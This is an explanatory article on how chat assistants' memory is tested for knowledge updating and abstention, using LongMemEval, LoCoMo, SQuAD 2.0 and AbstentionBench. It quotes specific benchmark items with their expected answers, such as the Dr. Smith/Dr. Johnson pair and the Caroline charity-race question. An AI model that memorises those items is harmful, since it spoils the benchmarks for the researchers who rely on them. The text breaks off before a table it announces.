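# Knowledge updating and abstention in chat assistants' memory: testing whether a model admits missing information

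## How chat assistants remember, and two ways they can be wrong about you

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can carry information about a person from one conversation into later ones. Developers call this memory, though the underlying language model does not change as people talk to it. Separate software keeps some record of past conversations as text and adds parts of it to the model's input when the person returns.

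A chat assistant that remembers past conversations can be wrong about its user in two ways that are hard to tell apart from its answers alone. It can repeat a user fact, meaning something the user stated or implied in an earlier conversation, after that fact has changed. It can also produce a fabrication, a specific answer that nothing in the earlier conversations supports. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) that test for both errors. Knowledge updating means answering with the new value of a changed fact instead of the old, stale value. Abstention means saying that the remembered history does not contain the answer.

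OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. The first version kept a list of short notes and relied on strong cues to write them, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, that such notes "tend to go stale over time". Since April 2025 a background process has also gone through past chats and revised what the assistant remembers, and the June 2026 release uses a stronger version of that process. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 for factual recall and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy.

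### From conversation to answer

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, describes memory assistants as three-stage pipelines: indexing, retrieval and reading. The history is a series of dated sessions, $(t_1, S_1), \ldots, (t_N, S_N)$, and the user asks the question at a later time $t_q$.

Indexing happens as conversations come in. The software turns each session into one or more items, each a pair $(k_i, v_i)$. The value $v_i$ is the text the system keeps, and the key $k_i$ is what a later search matches against. In simple systems, the key and value are the same text. Indexing can also edit or delete older items, which is one way to handle a fact that has changed.

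In the retrieval stage, the software forms a query from the user's question, scores the stored keys against it and returns the items whose keys match best, often five or ten. The scoring usually compares meaning. A small model converts the query and each key into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts concern similar things. In the reading stage, a language model called the reader model receives the question and the returned items and writes the answer. The user normally sees only that answer.

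Designs differ mostly in how much they do before the reader model runs. Full-context reading skips the first two stages and puts the whole history into the prompt. Raw-history retrieval indexes the original conversation turns and searches them. An explicit memory system uses a language model to rewrite the conversations into facts, notes or summaries, then searches those. Mem0, one such system, extracts facts from each exchange, compares each new fact with similar stored ones, and then adds, updates or deletes stored facts.

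In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three designs on the shorter version of LongMemEval, where each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives their results for full-context reading, the best raw-history set-up, and LightMem, the most accurate of the six explicit memory systems they tried.

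| Design | What the system stores | Language-model work before any question | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context reading | The history itself | None | 95,700 | 22.2% |
| Raw-history retrieval | Original turns | None | 1,800 | 78.0% |
| Explicit memory system (LightMem) | Extracted fact sentences | 6.2 minutes per conversation | 700 | 64.0% |

These figures may not hold under other test setups. The reader was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, and Zhou and colleagues cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens, so the full-context reader never saw some of the oldest sessions. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had found a smaller loss with GPT-4o, which was 60.6% correct when it read the full history and 87.0% correct when it read only the sessions that held the evidence. The lead of raw-history retrieval also depends on the search model. With the weaker search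 model that LightMem uses, its accuracy drops to 63.2%, slightly below LightMem's.

Commercial assistants combine these designs. Paying users of Claude can search their past chats by retrieval, and Claude also has a separate stored memory. ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and connected apps.

### Dr. Smith and Dr. Johnson

One pair of LongMemEval items shows both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues wrote their test conversations so that users reveal facts in passing. For example, someone who has bought a car asks about insurance rather than announcing the purchase. In item 2698e78f, the user asks for advice about sleep and mentions an upcoming session with a therapist, Dr. Smith, adding that "it's every two weeks". In a later conversation, about an overfull schedule, the user refers to seeing Dr. Smith every week. The developers of Hindsight, an explicit memory system,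 publish their benchmark results item by item, and they list the question as "How often do I see my therapist, Dr. Smith?" and the expected answer as "every week".

A second item has the same number with the ending "_abs", which marks an abstention question. The user again mentions seeing Dr. Smith, first every two weeks and then every week, but the question is now "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" The history never mentions a Dr. Johnson. According to the Hindsight results, the expected answer is that there is not enough information, with the explanation "You mentioned seeing Dr. Smith but not Dr. Johnson." LongMemEval has 30 such items, which Wu and colleagues made by altering ordinary questions into false-premise questions, which assume something that the history contradicts or never mentions.

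That definition covers two situations. The history may not contain what the user asks about (missing evidence), or it may contradict what the question assumes (conflicting evidence). Dr. Johnson is an example of missing evidence, since a person can have two doctors and mention only one. An example of conflicting evidence, which is not in the benchmark, would be the question "How often do I see my dentist, Dr. Smith?" The table shows the possible replies for each possible state of the history.

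| State of the history | Current value | Stale value | Fabrication | Abstention | Correction of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present: one frequency for Dr. Smith, never changed | **Right** | Cannot occur | Wrong | Wrong (over-abstention) | Wrong: the premise is true |
| Superseded: every two weeks, later every week | **Right**: "every week" | Wrong: "every two weeks" | Wrong: "once a month" | Wrong (over-abstention) | Wrong: the premise is true |
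| Missing: Dr. Johnson never comes up | None exists | None exists | Wrong: any frequency | **Right** | Wrong if it denies that Dr. Johnson exists |
| Contradicted: "my dentist, Dr. Smith" | Incomplete: leaves the mistake standing | Wrong | Wrong | Cautious, but withholds what the history does hold | **Right**: "Dr. Smith is your therapist; you see her every week" |

Over-abstention, in the fourth column, means abstaining even though the history contains the answer. An assistant that always abstained would get the whole third row right and the first two rows wrong.

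The missing row needs the most careful wording. The assistant can truthfully say "You have not mentioned a Dr. Johnson," but the history does not support "You don't see a Dr. Johnson," which is a claim about the user's life. Answering "every week" would also be a fabrication, even though the words come from a real conversation, because they were about someone else.

Some test items are hard to classify. In another abstention question, the user asks how many engineers they led when they started a new role as Software Engineer Manager, but the chat history shows that they started as Senior Software Engineer. Hindsight replied that the user leads five engineers as Senior Software Engineer. It gave the right title but did not point out that the question had the wrong one, and the reply was marked incorrect.

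### Where each error gets in

A wrong answer about Dr. Smith can start at any stage. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type short histories of three to six sessions into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and then put 97 questions to the assistants. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when given the full text. ChatGPT, running on the same model but relying on its memory, answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze 33.0%. Most of Coze's errors began when it failed to record something the user had said indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded the fact but altered it later when compressing its notes. Both are indexing errors. A system that never records "every week" will keep answering "every two weeks", and one that loses both statements can only abstain or guess. Both products have had two years to change, so the percentages describe only the 2024 versions, but both errors remain possible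 in any system that rewrites what users tell it.

Retrieval can fail even when the stored text is fine. Zhou and colleagues separated this failure from information lost in rewriting on a second benchmark, BEAM-100K, by skipping the search and giving the reader model the stored items that came from the relevant turns. MemoryBank and A-Mem then scored 79.5% and 78.8%, about the same as the 77.7% scored with the original turns. With a real search, they scored about 21 to 22 points lower, even at their best settings, because they had kept the information but could not find it. HyperMem and Mem0 reached only 55.0% and 59.1% without the search, which suggests that they lost information during the rewriting.

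The history has no answer to the question about Dr. Johnson, but a search that ranks items by similarity still returns its nearest matches. Hindsight's search returned 72 memories for that question. The first six were about Dr. Smith, and the seventh was about visiting an observation deck in Chicago. The reader model has to detect that none of them answers the question. Wu and colleagues leave the 30 abstention questions out of their retrieval scores because, as they explain in the instructions that accompany the data, those questions have no correct location in the history.

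Reading errors are common. Wu and colleagues found that, even with their best memory design, the search returned the right material but the reader still answered wrongly in 15% to 19% of all cases. These cases made up 40% to 50% of the errors.

When asked about a Dr. Johnson, Hindsight correctly replied that there was no information about one, but added that the user sees Dr. Smith every two weeks, which was out of date. Retrieval had worked, since the newer frequency was the top search result and the older one came second. According to the system's written reasoning, the reader chose the older frequency because it came with the user's own words, while the newer one came as a summary. The error occurred in the reader, but the form in which indexing had stored the two facts contributed to it. The LLM judge, a language model instructed to mark the answers, passed the reply because the expected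 answer concerned only Dr. Johnson. Hindsight got the frequency right on the companion question about Dr. Smith, where the two statements were seven months apart instead of three days. This single pair of replies doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

### Unanswerable questions before chat memory

Researchers were testing whether models would admit that they lacked an answer before chat assistants had memory. In the reading-comprehension tests of the 2010s, a system received a paragraph and a question and had to pick out the words in the paragraph that answered the question. In the first version of the best-known test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in its paragraph. A system could therefore do well by choosing the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported that answer.

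Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, closed that loophole with SQuAD 2.0. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. In a sample of 100, about a fifth swapped one name, number or date for another, the same change as replacing Dr. Smith with Dr. Johnson.

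The scoring gave full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question and nothing for any other reply. On answerable questions it used F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The best system scored 66.3, against 89.5 for people. A program that abstained every time would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer. Systems improved quickly, reaching an F-score of 83% by 2019 according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021).

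In SQuAD 2.0, the system was given all the evidence in a single paragraph. When a system must search for evidence, "no answer here" can mean either that the question has no answer or that the search missed it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports a hand analysis of 800 supposedly unanswerable questions in six languages. Some rested on false premises or were too vague to answer. Others had good answers on the web, but the search had failed to fetch the right article.

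Months of conversation add more difficulties, one of which is that facts change. "Every two weeks" and "every week" were both true when the user said them, and the assistant can only tell which one to give from their order. SQuAD 2.0 has no equivalent of this kind of knowledge update, because each of its paragraphs is fixed.

Proving that something is absent also gets harder as the chat history gets longer. Rajpurkar and colleagues had several people read a single paragraph per question and vote, yet 7% of the "unanswerable" questions in their sample turned out to have an answer. A LongMemEval history runs to about 115,000 tokens in the short version and 1.5 million in the long one, and most of it is filler from simulated users and public chat logs. Wu and colleagues chose the filler to avoid conflicts with the evidence, but in September 2025 they had to release a cleaned version because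 some of it could still interfere with the correct answers.

The record may also be incomplete. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation. If ChatGPT replies that it has no record of a Dr. Johnson, the user may never have mentioned one, or may have mentioned one in a chat without the detail being saved, and the reply would be the same in both cases.

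## The view that updating and abstaining are separate memory abilities

The fullest case for treating updating and abstaining as separate memory abilities is in LongMemEval, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in October 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They reason that people who use a chatbot for counselling or secretarial work expect it to know about their lives, which keep changing between conversations. A reliable assistant therefore has to manage "online recording, recalling, updating, and reasoning on the dynamically evolving user information", where "online" means while the conversations are still going on.

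Wu and colleagues divide chat assistants' memory into five abilities. Information extraction is recalling a single detail, multi-session reasoning is combining details from several conversations, and temporal reasoning is working with dates. The other two are abstention and knowledge updating, which they define as revising what the assistant knows when something about the user changes. Whether an assistant should abstain depends on what its user has said, so it should answer a question for one user and decline to answer the same question for another.

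Wu and colleagues judged that two earlier benchmarks, MemoryBank (194 questions about 15 users) and PerLTQA (8,593 questions), did not do enough to test combining many sessions or reasoning about time. No earlier benchmark, including LoCoMo (a 2024 benchmark of long conversations between two people), tested facts about the user that had changed.

LoCoMo had already tested a form of abstention by including questions that a system should refuse to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) counted 446 of them among LoCoMo's 1,986 questions. Many later papers skip these questions. For example, two papers on memory systems, *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) and *MemMachine* (2026), report LoCoMo results on only the other four categories. An overall score does not show that abstention was left out.

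An overall score can also be fairly high when one ability has failed almost completely. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on retrieving evidence from memory, gives results by question type for the memory system Mem0, which answered 71.8% of LongMemEval's questions correctly. Mem0 scored 97.1% on details the user had mentioned in a single session and 83.3% on knowledge updates, but only 17.9% on details the assistant had mentioned.

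Failures to abstain are especially easy to miss in the average score, because only 30 of the 500 questions test abstention. An assistant that fabricated answers to all 30 and answered the rest correctly would still score 94%. *Leto* (2026), another memory-system paper, measured 6.4% for a model with no memory, close to the 6% it would get by refusing every question.

General accuracy also doesn't predict what a system does when it lacks the answer. *Ground Truth First* (2026) sorted the errors of several memory systems into abstentions and specific wrong answers. Specific wrong answers were 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors and 62.7% of the least accurate system's. The most accurate system still gave the fewest specific wrong answers in total, because it made fewer errors.

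Separate scores for each ability also help developers, because one design change can improve one ability and weaken another. When Wu and colleagues replaced the stored conversations with facts extracted from them, overall accuracy fell because the extraction lost details, but accuracy on multi-session questions rose. They suggest it rose because a uniform list of facts is easier to search and combine.

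A breakdown by ability can't show at which stage an answer went wrong. *MemTrace* (2026) traced wrong answers back through several systems and found a different pattern of errors in each. Mem0's errors were the most varied, partly because it can update its memories, which adds a step that can fail. A low update score could come from that step, from the search or from the reader model.

### How LongMemEval builds its questions

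Each test item is a tuple $(\mathbf{S}, q, t_q, a)$, where $\mathbf{S}$ is the dated sessions, $q$ is the question, $t_q$ is the date the user asks it, and $a$ is the reference answer. Usually $a$ is a short phrase. For open-ended questions, such as requests for a recommendation, it describes what a good reply would take into account.

Wu and colleagues began with a list of 164 user attributes in five groups: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. The attributes include occupation, bedtime, aquarium keeping and the loss of loved ones. For each attribute, a language model (Llama 3 70B) wrote an invented account of a user's recent life and then proposed questions and answers based on it. Most of the proposals were too shallow or too alike, so the researchers kept about 5% of the roughly 1,000 generated for each question type and rewrote most of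 those.

They then broke each answer down into evidence statements, the facts needed to answer the question. A knowledge-update question needs an old statement and a new one about the same thing, such as two different frequencies of visits to the same therapist.

Each evidence statement had its own conversation. One copy of the language model played the assistant. Another played the user, with instructions to mention the fact only in passing and to avoid the other evidence statements for the same question. In an update question, the conversation with the new value should therefore not repeat the old value, so the assistant being tested has to connect the two itself. The researchers checked all of these conversations and edited about 70% of them, mainly to make sure that they included the fact, contained no other evidence, and mentioned dates the way people do in speech.

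The last step was to mix the evidence sessions with filler sessions. Half of the filler sessions are simulated conversations about other attributes. The rest come in equal parts from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. A program shuffles all the sessions, restores the order of the evidence sessions where it matters, and assigns dates. Each history has about 48 sessions in the short version, LongMemEval-S, and 500 in the long version, LongMemEval-M. Both versions use the same questions. Building the dataset took about 400 hours of human work.

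The 30 abstention questions are altered versions of ordinary questions from this finished set. One altered multi-session question, which appears in Hindsight's published results, is "How old will Rachel be when I get married?" The history gives the user's age, 32, and mentions that a friend named Rachel is getting married next year. Answering the question requires Rachel's age and the date of the user's wedding, and the history contains neither. To refuse correctly, as Hindsight did, the assistant has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom.

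The benchmark defines updating and abstention as separate abilities, but many of its published results mix them because an altered question keeps the label of the type it came from. The Dr. Johnson question, for example, counts as a knowledge-update item although the right response is to abstain. Papers that report 78 update questions include such items, while those that report 72 have removed them. Tables with one column for each question type, as in *Recall What Is Missing*, have no column for abstention.

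### What the 2024 tests found

In Wu and colleagues' pilot study of five models, GPT-4o lost the smallest share of its accuracy, dropping from 0.870 with only the evidence sessions to 0.606 with the full history. The other four models, all smaller and open, lost between 36% and 55%. Llama 3.1 70B lost the most, dropping from 0.744 to 0.334, below the 0.454 of the 8-billion-parameter version. Wu and colleagues concluded that even the best models of the time couldn't manage a growing history without an effective memory.

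Having a memory didn't guarantee correct answers either, since ChatGPT's tended to overwrite details as the chat went on. ChatGPT answered 71.1% of the 97 questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, but only 57.7% with the stronger GPT-4o. The gap was wider on multi-session questions, at 64.7% against 44.1%. A stronger model should be better at reading notes, so the loss probably happened when ChatGPT rewrote them. This is still a guess, because there were few questions and only one run of each.

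The study of ChatGPT and Coze used an early version of the dataset, which had no abstention questions. The researchers also left out questions about what the assistant had said and some questions about time. So although the paper made abstention a core memory ability, it provides no evidence on whether ChatGPT or Coze had it.

### Scores in late 2026

Several memory systems now score just above 90% on LongMemEval-S. *LycheeMemory V2* reports 92.2% with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader model. Far fewer papers give separate figures for updates and abstention. Yadav gives them for MemStrata and Letta, another memory system, using the same open reader model (Qwen 3.8 27B) for both. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) gives them for an engine called HOM-AIMOS.

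| System and limit on retrieved text | Updates | Abstention | All 500 questions | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemStrata, 24,000 tokens | 74 of 78 | 28 of 30 | 92.6% | Yadav |
| MemStrata, about 7,000 tokens | 73 of 78 | 27 of 30 | 84.0% | Yadav |
| Letta, 100,000 tokens (about 24,000 used) | 72 of 78 | 29 of 30 | 87.6% | Yadav |
| Letta, 8,000 tokens | 63 of 78 | 28 of 30 | 77.4% | Yadav |
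| HOM-AIMOS | 67 of 72 | 28 of 30 | 91.8% | Saidi |

Yadav's company makes MemStrata and Saidi built HOM-AIMOS, so each had an interest in the result. Yadav also discloses using the LongMemEval questions while developing MemStrata. The Letta results are perhaps stronger evidence, since Yadav had no reason to make a competitor look good.

The table gives some support for separate scores. When Letta could pass more text to the reader, it got nine more update questions right but only one more abstention question. MemStrata's overall score rose by 8.6 points with a larger text allowance, while its update and abstention counts each rose by one. The extra text mostly helped with other tasks, such as combining facts from several sessions.

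A difference of one or two questions in the abstention column isn't meaningful, so those scores can't be used to rank these systems. With 30 questions, a score of 28 is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 98%. When Yadav sent identical requests to the same reader a second time, 1.5% to 2.3% of the marks changed.

Update scores hold up fairly well in longer histories. On LongMemEval-M, where 24,000 tokens cover only about 1.6% of the history, MemStrata still answered 71 of the 78 update questions correctly. Its overall score fell to 85.4%, mostly because it did worse on multi-session and temporal questions.

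High abstention scores don't carry over so well to other material. On a sample from BEAM, a benchmark that also lists both abilities, the same MemStrata set-up scored 0.733 for updates and 0.575 for abstention. *RealCompanion* (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. An adapted version of the memory in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 0.804 on unanswerable questions, averaged over ten people. Supermemory, a commercial memory service, scored 1.000 for one person and 0.632 for another. Two people are too few to judge how well Supermemory abstains in general, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a score of 28 out of 30 on invented histories means the problem is solved.

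Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mem0's publicly reported score is 93.4%. *ZenBrain* (2026) lists it with other vendors' scores and warns that each comes from the vendor's own pipeline. Other papers report much lower scores for Mem0, with 71.8% in *Recall What Is Missing*, 69.2% in *Leto*, and 59.4% in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026). These three papers all propose their own systems or methods and may not have run Mem0 at its best.

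Letta's scores differ even more, from 87.6% in Yadav's test to 36.6% in *Leto*. Most of that gap probably comes from the set-up, since Yadav's reader received about 24,000 tokens of Letta's material per question, while the one in *Leto* received an average of 86 tokens.

Some published scores may come from different versions of the test. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) found one high score whose run log lists the evidence-only file, which has about two sessions per question instead of 40 to 60. Another paper reports 95.6% without naming the version or the judge. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that users have reported wrong answer labels in the LongMemEval repository, and argues that many questions test reasoning as much as memory. If so, an overall score partly measures the reader model's reasoning.

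Full-context reading, which involves no memory system, shows how large that part can be. *ZenBrain* measured a score of 52.2% for it on LongMemEval-S. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* got 66.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and step-by-step reasoning switched off, slightly more than any of the memory systems it tested. Yadav got 92.8% with Qwen 3.8 27B and reasoning switched on, or 464 correct answers, against 463 for MemStrata with the same reader. Wu and colleagues found that models can't cope with the full history, which was true of GPT-4o in 2024 but no longer holds for a good reader on the short version of the benchmark.

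*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) describes the memory vendors Zep, Letta, Mem0 and Supermemory as competing on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, with reported accuracies of roughly 70% to 93%. These companies sell memory to developers who build their own assistants. None of the scores above comes from the makers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or measures those assistants as their users meet them. Windows Report reproduced two figures for ChatGPT's 2026 memory, one for factual recall and one for long-term accuracy, but neither is labelled as updating or abstention. For the big consumer assistants, the 97 questions of August 2024 remain the closest thing to a LongMemEval result, and they don't measure abstention.

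### Overriding within a prompt, or revising a memory

Tanguturi objects that LongMemEval's update questions don't test memory. In Tanguturi's description, the system takes in the whole history in one go and then answers a question about it. The model can see both the old and the new statement, so the question only tests whether it uses the later one "within a single prompt". A model with a large enough context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could pass without a memory system.

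Tanguturi has a stricter definition of updating, under which a system must save both the old and the current value, keep them after the program shuts down, and be able to present the old value as history. By that standard, LongMemEval covers none of the seven properties that Tanguturi requires of a system with continuity. Tanguturi's company, Kenotic Labs, develops both a competing system and ATANT, the benchmark that defines those properties. That is a reason to check the argument, and readers can do so using LongMemEval's files and instructions.

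Whether the objection holds depends on how the tester feeds in the history. Wu and colleagues specify that the system receives the sessions "one by one" and answers after the last one. Many testers do the same. *MemMachine* describes loading the histories session by session and then answering from a search of the stored memory. In *MoM* (2026), Mem0 received the sessions in order, and a language model decided for each fact whether to add, update or delete.

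Under that procedure, the therapist question requires Mem0 to revise stored memory. "Every two weeks" is already stored when "every week" arrives, and Mem0 has to handle the older record before anyone asks about Dr. Smith. Tanguturi's description is accurate if the tester instead pastes the whole history into the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did in their tests of GPT-4o and the open models. Both procedures use the same 500 questions, so an update score means little unless the paper states which procedure it used.

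The claim about large context windows has become stronger since 2024. Yadav's full-context setup got one more question right than the memory system, as Tanguturi's argument predicts for the short version of LongMemEval. The objection is harder to apply to the long version, because its 1.5 million tokens exceed the context window of most models. Tanguturi puts LongMemEval's histories in the tens of thousands of tokens, but even the short version has 115,000.

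A weaker form of the objection still holds. Feeding sessions in one at a time lets a system revise its memory, but the questions don't require it to. MemStrata got 74 of the 78 update questions right by storing dated passages from the original conversations and giving the relevant ones to the reader. Yadav points out that this set-up never runs the company's mechanism for marking one fact as replaced by another, and warns against crediting that mechanism with the score.

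*MoM* also describes a method that resolves conflicting values only when the user asks a question. It retrieves the twelve best-matching messages and has a model check whether any two with different dates give different values for the same thing. If they do, the method drops the earlier message from the results and leaves the stored messages unchanged. The model doesn't have to judge which value is newer because the method uses the dates.

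Wu and colleagues' error analysis points to an even simpler way to answer knowledge-update questions, through ordinary information extraction. In about a tenth of the cases where the reader answered correctly, the search had not found all of the evidence. Most of these were knowledge-update questions for which the search had found the new statement but missed the old one. The reader answered correctly from the new statement, without any sign that something had changed.

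A good update score means that the user gets the current value, which is what the user wants. It is weaker evidence that the system has a distinct ability to revise what it remembers, since dated text, a good search and sometimes luck can produce the same answer. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on a system that revises its stored memories, similarly criticizes LongMemEval-S as "a cold-start test" that "does not exercise retrospective updates". In LongMemEval-S, the system loads a history and answers one question at the end. A tester could check whether the answer changed when it should by asking about Dr. Smith after the first conversation and again after the second.

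The successor benchmark makes the feeding order part of the test. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, require every memory system to offer two operations. Insert takes in one record and changes the memory, and Query returns material for a question:

$$\mathcal{M}_{j} = \mathrm{Insert}_{\mathcal{M}_{j-1}}(h_{j}), \qquad c = \mathrm{Query}_{\mathcal{M}_{m}}(q)$$

Here $h_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ records, $\mathcal{M}_j$ is the memory after the system processes $h_j$, and $c$ is the material given to the reader model. Every system uses the same reader model. The histories run to 25 million tokens in the smaller version and 115 million in the larger one, too long to paste into a prompt.

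The new benchmark still tests the two abilities separately, as "dynamic state tracking" and "premise awareness", but its records are about software agents working on websites, such as a shop and a forum, rather than about a person. Dynamic state tracking means knowing how a site changes when an agent acts on it, for example by submitting a form.

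## The view that abstention belongs to the answering model, not to memory

Many developers test their memory systems without any unanswerable questions. The argument is that a memory system only has to find what the user said, while the reader model has to notice when nothing in memory answers the question. On this view, noticing this is a general skill that the reader model would also need to answer questions about a contract or a news article. Few papers make this argument openly, but many follow it in practice, a habit that developed around the LoCoMo benchmark.

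### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo in 2024. The public version has ten conversations, each between two invented people who catch up over many sessions. Language models wrote the dialogue from a persona and a timeline of life events for each speaker, and human annotators checked it for consistency. According to *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system, the average conversation has 27 sessions of about 22 turns each. The average conversation is about 16,600 tokens long, roughly a seventh the length of a LongMemEval-S history.

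| Category | Questions | Share | What the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 42.3% | One detail from the conversation |
| Adversarial | 446 | 22.5% | Recognising that there is no answer |
| Temporal | 321 | 16.2% | Working with dates |
| Multi-hop | 282 | 14.2% | Combining several details |
| Open-domain | 96 | 4.8% | Outside knowledge as well as the conversation |

The adversarial questions have false premises, and many swap the two speakers. One asks what Caroline realised after her charity race, but Melanie ran the race. For this question, the data file gives only the tempting wrong answer, Melanie's conclusion that self-care is important, and no correct one.

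In the first version of their paper, which used a larger set of shorter conversations, Maharana and colleagues found that people handled 89.4% of the adversarial questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.2% when given about 4,000 tokens of the conversation, and Llama 2 70B scored 22.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 12.8% with the same amount of text. With 16,000 tokens, it did better in the other four categories, but its adversarial score fell to 2.1%.

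### From 1,986 questions to 1,540

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, April 2025), which introduced the memory system of that name, reported LoCoMo results for four question categories. It left out the adversarial category "because ground truth answers were unavailable", and added that a system should recognise these questions as unanswerable. Zep, a rival company, disputed much of the paper in a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*. For example, the paper scored Zep's product at 65.99%, while Zep put it at 75.14%. But Zep agreed about the adversarial category, calling it "unusable" for the same reason.

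The missing answers make marking less convenient, but still possible. Chhikara and colleagues themselves stated the right response, which is the same for every question in the category. In *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026), the LLM judge receives the tempting wrong answer and gives no marks to a reply that presents it as true. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) also keeps the category, as a possible sign of how trustworthy a system is, and marks replies by checking for a set phrase.

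Most later papers give no reason of their own for the exclusion. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) cites "the prior research". In October 2026, *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) cites "prior work", and *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites "the standard evaluation protocol". *AMA* lists four categories of LoCoMo questions and doesn't mention a fifth. A comparison page on Mem0's website calls LoCoMo "a 1,540-question long-term memory benchmark".

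LoCoMo has no knowledge-update questions either, so a score on the 1,540 questions doesn't measure stale values or fabricated answers to unanswerable questions. MemoryAgentBench, another memory benchmark, tests updating but has no abstention category.

Some of the 1,540 questions that stayed in also have faulty answers. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4% of those questions. One expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the speaker says only "this beauty" and the photo's caption reads "a red sports car". The car's model comes from an annotator's image search, which no memory system sees. A careful assistant would reply that the conversation doesn't name the model, and the answer key would count that as wrong. Another 24 questions credit a statement to the wrong speaker, a swap that many adversarial questions make on purpose.

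### What the exclusion does to a score

Let $a$ be a system's accuracy on the 1,540 ordinary questions and $b$ its accuracy on the 446 adversarial ones. Its score on the whole benchmark is

$$s = \frac{1540a + 446b}{1986} \approx 0.775a + 0.225b$$

Suppose a system gets 80% of the ordinary questions right and 20% of the adversarial ones. That is 1,232 plus about 89 correct answers, or 66.5% of all 1,986 questions. The paper that introduces the system will report 80%. A reader who has just that figure can tell only that the full score is between 62.0% (every adversarial question wrong) and 84.5% (every one right).

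Excluding the adversarial questions can also reverse a ranking. A second system with 75% on the ordinary questions and 70% on the adversarial ones would score 73.9% overall, seven points more than the first system. On the 1,540 ordinary questions alone, it would score five points less.

The answer key supplies an answer to each of the 1,540 questions, so guessing sometimes earns a mark and abstaining never does. A developer who tunes a system on these questions will therefore get the best score by having the reader model always answer. When users of the finished product ask about things they never mentioned, that setting will produce fabrications.

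### The principled reason

In *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, Ji, Li and Hooi (2026) leave out the adversarial category because that category tests whether a system detects unanswerable queries, while their subject is how a system reconstructs memories. This reason would still apply with a better answer key. They also mention, as a practical reason, that most of the systems they compare with theirs don't support the category.

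Their definition of memory access makes the argument clearer. A memory is a set of stored units, and using it means choosing some of those units for a query $x$. An ordinary search chooses them all at once, from the query alone. MRAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, chooses them one step at a time and takes into account the evidence it has already collected, $S^{(t-1)}$:

$$v^{(t)} = \pi^{(t)}(x, S^{(t-1)}), \qquad S^{(t)} = S^{(t-1)} \cup \{v^{(t)}\}$$

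Here $v^{(t)}$ is the unit chosen at step $t$ and $\pi^{(t)}$ is the rule for choosing it. In the paper's example, the system has to connect one of Nate's video game tournaments with something Caroline was doing. A plain search finds only Nate's tournaments. MRAgent uses the tournament's date, July, to search for what Caroline did that month.

With either method, the memory outputs a selection of stored material. The history contains no answer to an unanswerable question, so no selection can be correct and the memory can't be scored on that question. Wu and colleagues left abstention questions out of LongMemEval's retrieval scores for much the same reason. They still counted those questions in the accuracy of the final answers, because the user sees only the answer.

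Most papers that drop the adversarial questions don't apply this reasoning to the other categories. They keep the 96 open-domain questions, which need outside knowledge from the reader model. Multi-hop questions also depend partly on that model's reasoning. If a memory test should exclude questions that depend on the reader model, it should exclude much of LoCoMo.

The line between memory and answering is also unclear in MRAgent. A language model decides at each step which path to follow through the stored material, keeps what is relevant to the question and discards the rest. Those judgements are already part of detecting that nothing relevant is stored. The argument for leaving abstention to the answering model fits a plain similarity search better, since that returns its nearest matches whatever the question.

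### Abstention without a memory system

The best support for the view comes from tests that involve no memory system. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. The datasets include SQuAD 2.0 and others that cover medicine, mathematics, moral dilemmas and web searches. In one example, a dog's owner says the prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

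Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions into six kinds. For each kind, the last column of the table gives a similar question for the user who sees Dr. Smith. The questions in that column are not in the benchmark.

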